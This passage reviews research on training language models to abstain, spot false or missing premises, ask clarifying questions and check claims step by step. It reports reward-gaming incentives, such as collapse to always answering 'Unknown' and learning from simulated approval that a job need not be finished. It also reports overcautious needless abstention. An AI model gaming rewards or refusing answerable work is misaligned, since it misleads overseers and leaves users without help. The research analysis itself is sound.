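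Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) found an even clearer case in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They generated puzzles about restaurant prices. Each sentence relates the prices of two dishes, and the model must work out the price of another, which takes 5 to 14 steps. In half the puzzles, they removed a link that the solution needed, so the correct answer was "Unknown". Outside knowledge doesn't help, so the puzzles test only whether the model can tell what follows from the premises.

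Three small Qwen models solved fewer than 1% of the answerable puzzles before training. The researchers then trained them with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. All three models ended up answering "Unknown" every time, which was right only for the unanswerable puzzles. The incentive rule predicts this, since *u* was 50% and *c* was close to zero. Further training could not change the models' answer, because when every attempt at a puzzle gets the same score, there is no above-average attempt to strengthen.

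The researchers' remedy, called ANCHOR, adds a correct worked solution to every group of attempts, as if the model had written it, so that at least one attempt scores well and the others look worse by comparison. With this method, a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters got 99.3% of both kinds of puzzle right. The other models improved less. The 3-billion-parameter model, from an older Qwen generation, solved 39.4% of the answerable puzzles and recognised 91.9% of the unanswerable ones, while the smallest model solved 22.9% and recognised 98.3%.

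Starting with easier puzzles raises *c* and can prevent the collapse. After practising on puzzles with five dishes, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 99.0% of the answerable full-size puzzles and recognised 89.2% of the unanswerable ones. The smallest model still collapsed, and the 3-billion-parameter model also failed when its practice puzzles had eight dishes.

ANCHOR needs correct solutions, which were easy to get here because a program generated them along with the puzzles. For most questions that people ask, developers would have to collect solutions first. These puzzles also contain only one kind of fault, a missing link. In a second set of puzzles, on logical inference, the researchers also negated or swapped premises. Overall accuracy on that set was 78% to 86% with ANCHOR, compared with 50% to 78% with plain GRPO.

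### Rewarding models for stopping

Reasoning models often notice that information is missing and then carry on until they produce an answer anyway. The reward in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, called SURE, targets this habit. For each attempt, the score is

0.5 + 0.5 × *a* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

where *a* is 1 if the model correctly answered or abstained and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A second model looks for that sentence. If it finds none, the last term is zero.

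The reward is lowest for a model that notices the fault and answers anyway. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10. It scores about 0.92 if it abstains at sentence 12, and 0.625 if it continues to sentence 40 before abstaining. If it guesses at sentence 40 instead, it scores 0.125, which is less than the 0.5 for a wrong answer from a model that never noticed the gap.

A model could avoid the penalty by mentioning the gap later or not at all. The researchers found that the first mention stayed in about the same position or moved earlier, while the reasoning as a whole became shorter.

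They trained four reasoning models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and compared SURE with two simpler rewards. One scored only accuracy, and the other also penalized length, regardless of what the reasoning contained. The last two columns of the table show results for only the 4-billion-parameter models on a subset of AbstentionBench with subjective questions, false-premise questions and their answerable counterparts.

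| Reward | Average reasoning on unanswerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained on subjective and false-premise questions | Correct on their answerable counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 tokens | | 46% | 64% |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 tokens | −2 points | 73% | 56% |
| Accuracy and length | 243 tokens | −9 points | 73% | 57% |
| SURE | 591 tokens | −3 points | 61% | 66% |

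All three rewards made the models abstain more on unanswerable questions. SURE's clearest advantage is that it halved the length of the reasoning on these questions with little loss of accuracy. The simpler rewards produced more abstention on subjective and false-premise questions than SURE did, but also more errors on answerable questions, so the better choice depends on which kind of error matters more. Subjective and false-premise questions made up only 17% of the AbstentionBench questions in the test, so the figures for them are rough.

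Six in ten training questions were unanswerable. Under the incentive rule, a model that couldn't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones would have done best by always abstaining. The models lost little accuracy, which shows that they mostly avoided this, although their prompts warned them that information might be missing.

The researchers also compared SURE with the steering method of Liu, Liu and colleagues, which relies on a model's internal signals. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the steering method needlessly abstained on 33.3% of answerable questions and recognised no more unanswerable questions than the model did without it. The SURE-trained version did better, but still needlessly abstained on 18.4% of answerable questions.

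### Rewarding confidence that builds gradually

Another approach is to discourage a model from settling on an answer before it has reasoned. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, interrupted models at regular points in their reasoning and asked for the final answer. If a model already gives its eventual answer at the start, the reasoning that follows probably does little to produce it. On a test of common sense, reasoning that followed such an early answer contained 2.8 times as many logical flaws as reasoning in which confidence grew gradually. On three harder tests, it contained only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many.

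Their training method, progressive confidence shaping, interrupts each attempt at six points from the beginning to the end of the reasoning and measures how often the model gives the correct answer at each point. It multiplies the six results by the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, adds them up, and subtracts a multiple of the total from the attempt's score. If the model is always right at all six points, the total is zero and the score doesn't change. If the chance of a correct answer rises from 0 to 1 during the reasoning, the total is negative and the score goes up.

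Gai and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. On hard puzzles, accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary GRPO to 61.1% with their method, and the share of attempts with flawed reasoning fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Part of the gain came because the method, as a side effect, gives partial credit to failed attempts that pass through the correct answer. When the researchers applied the shaping only to successful attempts, accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42. Gains on science questions were smaller, at 3 to 6 points.

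On a safety benchmark, the researchers added a misleading hint to each mathematics problem, such as a wrong answer attributed to an authority. After the new training, a Qwen model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning on 22.2% of competition problems, compared with 15.2% after ordinary GRPO. On a harder version of the school problems, the share was 8.2%, compared with 5.4%. A program detected these acknowledgements by searching for phrases such as "the hint" or "professor", and it counted them whether or not the model followed the hint. The result is therefore evidence that the model became somewhat more open about what it had read, but not that it became better at rejecting false claims.

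None of these experiments trained models on faulty problems, and confidence shaping might not suit such problems without changes. It relies on a known correct answer and rewards confidence that comes late. When a problem lacks a necessary number, a good model may notice this in its second sentence and should stop there. SURE rewards that behaviour, but confidence shaping would give a higher score to a model that took longer to become sure.

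### False premises about images

Most of these methods deal mainly with missing information. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to false premises in questions about images. A model that can interpret images picked out a fact in a photograph, such as an object's colour or the relation between two people, and wrote a short caption that included it. A second model then replaced the fact with a false one and wrote a question that stated the falsehood while asking about something else in the picture. To write sound questions, the second model kept the true fact. The facts fell into 13 categories, from the number of objects to common-sense knowledge.

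The training method, JBA-GRPO, began with supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked examples that pointed out the error. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for using the required format, answering correctly and reasoning soundly. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was coherent and supported the conclusion. The reward for reasoning is meant to stop a model from earning the full reward when it objects for a bad reason, as the models fine-tuned on drug names often did.

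The improvement was modest. After training, 86.2% of the questions the model flagged really had a false premise, up from 84.0%. Of the questions it accepted, 74.9% were sound, up from 70.9%, so a quarter still had a false premise. The trained model did better than the original in all three broad groups of categories, but the same automated process produced both the training and the test questions. Li, Fang and colleagues also didn't report results after fine-tuning alone, so the reinforcement learning may have contributed only part of the gain.

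## Can models learn to ask before they answer or act?

Models can learn to ask for missing information, and their results usually improve when they do. Asking about a faulty problem can let the model go on to solve it, whereas only declining leaves the user without an answer. To ask well, the model must judge when a question is worth the user's time and work out what to ask. Nearly all the training so far uses simulated users who know what they want and tell the truth.

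### The value of a question

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the result by more than the question costs the user in time and effort. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea from decision theory to agents, which are models that take actions such as booking flights or editing files:

net value of a question = expected result after the reply − expected result of acting now − cost of asking

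The agent compares several possible questions and asks the one with the highest net value. When no question has a positive net value, it acts.

Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a user wants the morning flight rather than the evening one. The right booking is worth 10 points and the wrong one is worth nothing. Booking now earns 7 points on average and asking first earns 10, so the question is worth 3 points before any deduction for interrupting the user. If the tickets are non-refundable and a mistake loses 20 points, booking now earns only 1 point on average, and the question is worth 9. If the agent is 95% sure and a mistake loses nothing, the question is worth half a point, which may not justify the interruption.

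A simpler rule is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but it treats the refundable and non-refundable tickets alike. Dong and colleagues tested both approaches on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, varying the penalty for asking. Calculating the value of each question matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

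Sometimes the user can easily correct a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes this into account when deciding whether to ask a question, and it often acts and waits for a correction instead. On household tasks where users could not correct it, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated users' preferences without any training. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, which fits the earlier evidence that they tend to continue when information is missing.

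These calculations cover only the possibilities the agent considers. If the agent is certain of a false premise, it calculates that the user's reply would change nothing, so asking about the premise appears to have no value. The approach therefore suits missing premises better than false ones.

### Learning when to ask

In April 2026, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, introduced GRIL, a form of reinforcement learning in which the conversation continues after the model notices that something is missing. It works as follows:

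1. The researchers take a mathematics problem and delete one sentence that contains a number. Another language model checks that the problem has become unsolvable.
2. The model in training either gives an answer or replies "insufficient information".
3. If it gives an answer, the training program tells it that the answer is wrong and lets it try again, for up to four turns in total.
4. If it replies "insufficient information", the program supplies the deleted sentence, and the model tries to solve the complete problem.

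In one problem, the model had to add the remainders from dividing an unknown integer by 3 and by 5, but was given no information about the integer. Before training, the model answered 15 and repeated that answer in all four turns. After training, it replied that the information was insufficient. The program then supplied the remainder from dividing the integer by 15, which was 7, and the model correctly answered 3.

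Half the training problems are complete, so that the model doesn't learn to ask every time. The reward depends on the kind of problem:

- Incomplete problem: 0.3 × 0.5<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.7 × *s*
- Complete problem: *s* − 2 × *q*

*n* is the number of failed attempts before the model asks, *s* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and *q* is 1 if the model asks needlessly and 0 otherwise. If the model never asks about an incomplete problem, its reward is 0. These formulas set the paper's base rewards for detecting a gap and for a correct answer to 1.

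| Problem | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Asks at once, then solves it | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |
| Incomplete | Fails once, asks, then solves it | 0.15 + 0.7 = 0.85 |
| Incomplete | Asks at once, then gets it wrong | 0.3 |
| Complete | Solves it without asking | 1 |
| Complete | Asks needlessly, then solves it | 1 − 2 = −1 |

In the published version of the paper, Qiu and colleagues correctly argue that these rewards make asking the best action whenever a problem is incomplete, but the model has to judge for itself whether it is. A needless question loses the model 2 points, while trying an incomplete problem before asking loses it only 0.15. The model should therefore ask first only if it is more than 93% sure that something is missing. Otherwise it does better to guess and see whether the program rejects the answer. Guessing first is riskier outside training, because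 a user may not know that the answer is wrong.

The table shows results for two Qwen models on 865 school mathematics problems, each with a necessary fact removed. A problem counts as solved if the model reaches the right answer after receiving the missing fact.

| Version | 1.5B model: gap detected | 1.5B model: solved | 3B model: gap detected | 3B model: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.6% | 1.8% | 28.0% | 20.6% |
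| Told that facts may be missing | 45.7% | 21.0% | 81.5% | 54.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.6% | 31.6% | 90.3% | 62.7% |
| GRIL | 90.8% | 61.6% | 88.0% | 73.5% |

The smaller model's rise from 4.6% to 90.8% overstates the effect of training. GRIL's models had instructions to reply "insufficient information" when necessary, so the fairer comparison is with the untrained model given a similar warning. In that comparison, detection roughly doubled, from 45.7% to 90.8%, and the share of problems solved nearly tripled.

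After supervised fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model detected slightly more gaps than it did after GRIL, but it solved fewer problems. Fine-tuning trained it to imitate conversations written by GPT-4o-mini, whereas GRIL also rewarded it for using the supplied fact correctly. The smaller model's results also depended on better problem-solving. When it detected a gap, it solved 37.3% of problems before training and 66.9% afterwards. If only its detection had improved, it would have solved about 34% of all the problems instead of 61.6%.

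The training caused few needless requests. On a mix of complete and incomplete problems, the published scores imply that after training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrongly reported missing information in about 3.5% of complete problems, up from 2.2%. The larger model's rate fell from 2.5% to 1.7%. Both models also solved more of the complete problems, though part of that gain probably comes from the extra math practice.

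Penalizing delayed detection raised the detection rate from 89.4% to 93.6% and cut the length of replies by nearly half, but it also lowered the share of problems the model solved from 65.9% to 61.7%.

On questions outside mathematics, the smaller model's rate of detecting gaps rose by 11 to 21 percentage points after training. The larger model's rate barely changed, rising by 2 points on one set and falling by 1.8 on the other, although it solved more questions in both sets.

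GRIL trains a model to recognise when to ask, but not what to ask. The reply "Insufficient information" is enough to obtain the missing sentence, even if the model is wrong about which fact is missing. A real user given that reply would have to work out which fact to supply.

### Learning what to ask

A vague clarifying question may get a useless reply. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) describe a simulated user who asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

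Their method, CIGAsk, combines three rewards. One depends on how closely the final answer matches the correct one. Another, the counterfactual information gain, measures how much the user's reply helped:

gain = log *P*(correct answer, given the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without the reply)

A fixed copy of the model calculates both probabilities. If the reply doubles the probability of the correct answer, the gain is about 0.69. If the user only repeats the request, the gain is close to zero. If the copy weren't fixed, the scoring would shift as the model learned. When the researchers let the model in training score its own questions, it asked clarifying questions for only 23% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% with the fixed copy.

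The remaining reward concerns when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, but gets no bonus for answering one directly.

Li and colleagues removed the last two rewards separately and together, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and questions about financial tables. The answer scores run from 0 to 100.

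| Training | Answer score | Answer score when the model asked | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rewards | 80 | 77 | 87% | 26% |
| No reward for when to ask | 74 | 73 | 17% | 4% |
| No reward for helpful replies | 74 | 70 | 76% | 17% |
| Neither | 68 | 66 | 9% | 4% |

Rewarding the model for deciding correctly when to ask mainly affects how often it asks, while rewarding helpful replies improves the answers that follow. These results come from single training runs, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. A model trained only with supervised fine-tuning never asked. An untrained model, given the choice, asked more often when requests were clear (41%) than when they were ambiguous (33%).

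Asking for clarification on 26% of clear requests produces many needless questions, because most requests are clear. Only 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, about six in ten of the model's clarifying questions were needless. The same training worked much better on Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. With the same mix, about one in six of its clarifying questions would be needless.

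### When users will answer only a few questions

Some requests leave out far more than a user would be willing to explain. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) study this problem with image requests in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They start with a detailed description of a photograph, hide 1 to 15 details, and have a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model then questions a simulated user who has the full description but answers only what the model asks. After that, the Qwen model writes its own description for an image generator.

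The reward is the share of hidden details that appear in that final description. If the researchers hid five details and the description includes three, the model earns 0.6. Unlike CIGAsk, which scores each reply separately, this method scores only the outcome of the whole conversation. During training, the model has to keep asking until it reaches a fixed limit or the user stops, so it learns which questions to ask but not when to stop.

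When the model was allowed one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it could not ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than from guessing more accurately.

The trained model recovered fewer details when it could decide how many questions to ask than when the researchers fixed the number. It usually stopped too early. The researchers also trained a model with impatient users, who might stop answering at any point, to teach it to ask the most important questions first, but this had no clear benefit. With impatient test users and a fixed limit, this model recovered 65.9% of the details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

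M R and colleagues also tested the model with 76 people. Each participant tried to recreate photographs by writing a request and then answering as many of the model's questions as they wished, up to 15. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per image with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one. By an automatic measure, answering questions brought the image closer to the photograph with both models, but by nearly twice as much with the trained one. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer replies, but a round still took 94 seconds less on average.

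This is the strongest evidence here that training with simulated users can help real people. But the participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always had a correct answer available. People who are still deciding what they want may find the same questions much harder to answer.

### Asking before changing software

An agent may discover that it lacks information only when an action fails. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent asks the user a question after a call to an outside tool fails for this reason. This works if the failure is obvious and harmless. But a programming agent can make a change that runs without error and still does the wrong thing, so it needs to ask beforehand.

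Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions help such an agent. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 reports of software problems to leave out one or more kinds of information, such as the error message, the expected behaviour or the software version. On 700 of these rewritten reports, the agent's corrected program passed all its tests 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% with the full reports.

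Information about the error was most strongly associated with success, possibly because an error message can lead the agent to the faulty file. Details of how to make the change came second, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the two firmly. The researchers also argue that the details people omit most often are not the most useful ones. Their evidence is unclear, because the paper gives two figures for the share of unclear reports that lacked error information, 33% in the text and 65% in a table.

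A question about an important detail is still useless if the user can't answer it. Most users can share an error message or look up their Python version, but few could describe the order in which a program's internal components run. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer. This is a rough test, since a real user may know more than they wrote or may have copied something they don't understand.

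They used these findings to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes questions for the programming agent. Its reward is the average of four scores:

- how many questions avoid asking for information already in the report
- how many are specific to this report and different from one another
- how many the user can answer
- how important the requested information is, based on the earlier experiment.

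A set of questions that scores too low on one measure gets no points and isn't scored on the later ones. This stops the model from gaining points with easy questions whose answers are already in the report. Using the agent's final success as the reward would be more direct, but the researchers judged it too demanding because every set of questions would require a full attempt at the programming task.

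They tested CLARITI on 250 reports, with GPT-5 playing the user:

| Source of questions | Tasks completed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered three quarters of the success lost to missing information. It completed only three more tasks than GPT-5, so its main advantage was that it asked 41% fewer questions. About 26% of its questions were about the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

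Even so, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, or roughly one per report. Removing the reward for answerable questions cut the success rate to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its instructions, but the figures do not fit this explanation well. Without that reward, 34% of the model's questions were still answerable, about the same share as for GPT-5 nano, whose questions raised success to 29.6%. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave the second-highest share of any version, 38%, but a success rate of only 24.2%. The number of useful replies and how important their content is probably matter more than the share of questions that users can answer.

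### What simulated users leave untested

Simulated users let researchers run thousands of training conversations cheaply, but they may not behave like real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than human users. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents on the hardest tasks and overestimated them on moderately hard ones. But in *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators could not reliably tell simulated users from real ones in programming sessions. They mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

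A simulated user can sound realistic and still judge an agent's work badly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a request for a video channel package that included a logo and a banner. One agent delivered files and another supplied only prompts for making the images, but the simulated user responded to both with similar approval. If training rewarded such approval, a model could learn that it doesn't need to finish the job.

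The methods described here avoid that problem by comparing the result with a known answer or checking the questions themselves, but they still depend on cooperative replies. Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when the user answers "I don't know", and found that GRIL's smaller model stopped without inventing a fact in 86.7% of cases, up from 62.5% before training. Mixing irrelevant remarks into the reply was more disruptive. The same model then solved 47.2% of the problems, up from 12.8% before training.

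Neither test includes a false reply. In GRIL's training, the supplied sentence is always true, and the model gets a reward of 0.7 for using it to calculate the right answer. It gets no reward for checking whether the sentence is plausible. The training therefore gives a model no incentive to check replies, and might even make it less likely to do so.

CIGAsk provides some accidental evidence about the effect of wrong replies. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model as the simulated user, its replies often misstated the intention it was given. In a check of eight ambiguous requests, only one reply matched the hidden intention. Another reply, for example, asked for research and development expenses when the intention was administrative expenses. The model trained with this user asked about 46% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% when GPT-4o was the user, and its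 answers after asking were much worse. Asking brought less reward because the replies seldom helped, and the training did not reward the model for noticing a wrong reply.

Real users may also give wrong replies, whether because they are mistaken or because they want help that the model would otherwise refuse.

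## Can models check claims one by one as they reason?

Models can catch more false premises by checking each claim in a question separately. One such method raised the accuracy of small models on faulty questions by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. But a model can recognise a falsehood and still base its answer on it. In one study, research agents adopted false conclusions from documents that their underlying models had identified as misleading.

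### The usual procedure

Kim and colleagues set out the procedure in 2021, and many later methods follow it. For the question "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?", it works like this:

1. Extract the presuppositions. "Which linguist" presupposes that a linguist was responsible, and "the lightbulb" presupposes that there is such a thing.
2. Restate each one as a claim that makes sense without the question: "Some linguist invented the lightbulb" and "The lightbulb exists".
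3. Check each claim against the model's own knowledge or against retrieved text, such as an encyclopedia page.
4. Respond. If every claim holds, answer the question. If one is false, correct it. If the evidence doesn't settle a claim, abstain or say what is uncertain.

Here the first claim is false and the second is true, so the reply should say that no linguist invented the lightbulb. Kim and colleagues' system checked only whether a Wikipedia page supported a claim, so it replied more cautiously that there was insufficient evidence that any linguist had invented it.

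Their program extracted presuppositions with grammatical rules, and 83% of 162 that it produced were valid. It misparsed fixed phrases, turning "bachelor's degree" into the claim that a bachelor has a degree. Newer methods use a language model instead. One of them first turns the question into a statement. When no outside text is available, it has the model write its own background passages, which may help the model recall a relevant fact but can't help if it learned the fact wrong.

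Restating the claim matters because models often get a fact right in isolation and wrong in context. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen models 2,500 questions. Whenever a wrong answer came from a factual error, a larger model found the faulty step and turned it into a separate question. In nearly 70% of all cases with errors in the reasoning, the small model then answered that question correctly.

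The check is the weakest part of the procedure. Wang and colleagues found that checkers reject many true claims they cannot confirm. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), when Llama 3.1 8B was told to look for false premises, it challenged 74% of them but also 57% of sound questions.

### DEDUCE

*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEDUCE, which adds a planning stage between the check and the answer. One of its test questions asks why the chemist William Lipscomb won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1977 after winning the physics prize in 1976. In fact, he won only one Nobel Prize, for chemistry in 1976.

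In the first stage, the model extracts three claims: that Lipscomb won the physics prize in 1976, that he won the chemistry prize in 1977, and that there was a specific reason for the 1977 prize. It checks each claim separately and then looks for contradictions between them. It marks the first two as false and writes a short summary of what is wrong. It marks the third as true, although Lipscomb never won that prize. The claims are meant to be independent, but the third presupposes the second.

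In the second stage, the model drafts a plan for correcting the question. Another prompt has it review the plan for missed errors, needless corrections and anything that would stop the user from getting an answer. If several rounds of review don't settle the plan, a third prompt has the model decide and write the final version. For Lipscomb, the plan is to say that he didn't win the physics prize, correct the year of his chemistry prize and explain why he won it. In the last stage, the model follows the plan and explains that he won for his work on boranes, compounds of boron and hydrogen.

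The model relies only on its own knowledge, so DEDUCE can help it use facts it would otherwise have ignored but can't supply facts it lacks. The model also makes mistakes when it checks claims, even in the published examples. Asked what kind of clothing is illegal in the United States, it marked as false the claim that some types are illegal, but then picked the correct answer from a list, which was that most clothing is legal except for certain masks.

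### The prompted and trained versions

The prompted version of DEDUCE needs no training, but it uses many separate prompts. The Lipscomb question takes nine prompts even if the reviewer approves the first plan: one to extract the claims, three to check them, and one each for contradictions, the summary, the plan, the review and the answer.

The trained version replaces these prompts with two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. In the first, the model learns to detect and summarise errors in questions, using examples that GPT-4o produced with the prompted version. In the second, it learns to write the corrected answer from examples generated by Qwen 2.5 14B. The researchers kept only examples with correct results.

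They say this teaches the model to deliberate internally. However, their formula for the second round pairs each question with only the final answer, so the model may have learned what a good correction looks like without learning to check claims one by one.

### MisFactQA

Wang, Sun and colleagues also built a test set, MisFactQA, because most existing questions contain only one error. They started with facts about Nobel Prizes, a collection of misinformation from real and simulated conversations, and a public set of questions. With GPT-4o's help, they broke each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, then replaced the object with a wrong one of the same type. For example, they changed the year of David Trimble's Nobel Peace Prize from 1998 to 1999. They then put the false claim into a question.

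Some questions contain a single false premise, some contradict themselves, and others combine several errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the questions first, and then two people checked all of them. The researchers kept only the questions on which both people fully agreed. The final set has 1,140 questions, 540 for training and 600 for testing.

To compare kinds of error, the researchers wrote different versions of questions about the same facts. Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered 75% of the versions without errors, 45% of those with a contradiction, 25% of those with several errors and 15% of those with a single false premise. A contradiction is easier to detect because both conflicting statements are in the question, whereas a false premise conflicts only with something the model has to recall.

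### Results and cost

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MisFactQA and on FalseQA, the earlier collection of obviously false premises. In the plain extract-and-check method, GPT-4o extracted and checked the assumptions, and the results were used to produce an answer.

| Method | FalseQA: Qwen 2.5 7B | FalseQA: Llama 3.1 8B | FalseQA: Gemma 3 12B | MisFactQA: Qwen 2.5 7B | MisFactQA: Llama 3.1 8B | MisFactQA: Gemma 3 12B |
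|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 52 | 44 | 37 | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| Examples in the prompt | 53 | 57 | 43 | 49 | 64 | 36 |
| Plain extract-and-check | 61 | 59 | 52 | 45 | 33 | 26 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66 | 48 | 54 | 61 | 45 | 38 |
| DEDUCE, prompted | 71 | 69 | 73 | 61 | 70 | 58 |
| DEDUCE, trained | 78 | 74 | 80 | 65 | 71 | 65 |

On MisFactQA, plain extract-and-check improved accuracy by only 2 to 6 points, even though a stronger model did the checking. The prompted version of DEDUCE improved it by 22 to 40 points. Much of this gain seems to come from the planning stage. Without that stage, the prompted Llama model's accuracy fell from 70% to 45%. The model still corrected most of the errors in 70% of the questions, down from 79%, so it often noticed what was wrong without reaching the right answer. Removing the error summary but keeping the plan lowered accuracy by only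 4 points, probably because the planning prompt also tells the model to look for errors.

The trained version had the highest accuracy in every column, but its training used other questions from both collections. It was also sometimes worse than the prompted version at resisting false claims. On MisFactQA, the trained Gemma model was completely misled by 27% of the questions, compared with 20% for the prompted one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that was not used for training, the researchers report results only for the prompted version. Its gains ranged from 3 points for Qwen to 18 for Llama.

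These results also leave over-correction unmeasured. The test data included 213 sound questions from FalseQA, but the researchers give no separate results for them.

The researchers measured how many tokens the trained version of DEDUCE used on two stronger models. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 65% to 84% on FalseQA and from 65% to 83% on MisFactQA, while its average output grew from 15 to 74 tokens and from 28 to 90. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 70% to 88% on FalseQA and from 70% to 85% on MisFactQA, while its output grew from 10 to 74 tokens and from 25 to 101. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning used more tokens and barely changed accuracy. But including examples in the prompt brought DeepSeek-V3 to 84% on MisFactQA, one point below the trained version. The researchers give no token counts for the prompted version, which must use many more tokens because it needs so many prompts.

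### Checking the reasoning itself

Even if the premises of a question are sound, a model can introduce unsupported claims as it reasons. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, check each step of a model's reasoning with formal logic. A language model translates the step into first-order logic, a precise notation for statements about objects and their properties. A program called Z3 then works out whether the step follows from what the model has already established. The possible results are:

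- **Valid:** the step follows from earlier steps, if necessary with an added premise from the question, a supplied document or common sense.
- **Contradicted:** the step conflicts with something already established.
- **Ungrounded:** the step does not follow, and no suitable premise can be found to support it.
- **Untranslatable:** the step cannot be put into the notation.

Suppose a question includes the facts that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. Under a rule in a document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit. The model reasons that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 and therefore qualifies. His age does not follow from his birth year by logic alone, so VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, which makes the step valid. If the model had concluded that Charlie did not qualify,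 the step would be contradicted. If the rule were not in the document, a step that stated it would be ungrounded.

The labels depend on the exact translation. Feng, Weir and colleagues say that "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict the premise about age. But that premise sets only an upper limit of 18. Charlie could be 12, so the step should be labeled ungrounded instead.

A more serious limitation for catching false premises is that VeriCoT treats the question as a source of support. If Charlie was really born in 1995, reasoning from the question's false birth year would still be valid. A second model can check whether a premise comes from the text, but not whether the text is true. VeriCoT does list the premises that a conclusion depends on, which would make them easier for a person or another program to check.

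The researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning. The last column of the table is calculated from their published figures.

| Test | Reasoning that passed | Answers correct when it passed | Answers correct when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial logic problems | 45% | 94% | 61% |
| Tax law | 15% | 87% | 79% |
| Biomedical questions | 25% | 84% | 80% |

Passing the check is good evidence that an answer to a logic problem is correct, but only weak evidence for an answer to a biomedical question. In law and biomedicine, most of the reasoning that failed the check still led to the right answer, so a system that withheld every answer whose reasoning failed would be far too cautious.

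Feng, Weir and colleagues used the results for training, but only as pass or fail. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Claude's reasoning that had passed, and it reached 51.1% accuracy on the logic problems, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen reasoning. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, on pairs of one passing and one failing chain of reasoning. This raised the pass rate from 23.2% to 27.8%, but accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 51.8%.

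Claude received feedback on what to fix, based on the more specific labels. On the logic problems, the share of reasoning that passed rose from 45% to 60% with this feedback, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. Reasoning can therefore become easier to verify without the answers becoming more accurate.

Hu, Hu and colleagues build step checks into reinforcement learning by extending GRPO to compare each step of an attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question. A step scores 1 if another attempt supports it, −1 if the attempt contradicts it and 0 otherwise, and comparisons with correct attempts carry more weight. Training then favours the steps with more support. On HaluEval, a test of hallucination, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 52.4 with this method and 51.1 with ordinary GRPO. The method can miss false premises, because attempts that all accept the same false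 premise will support each other.

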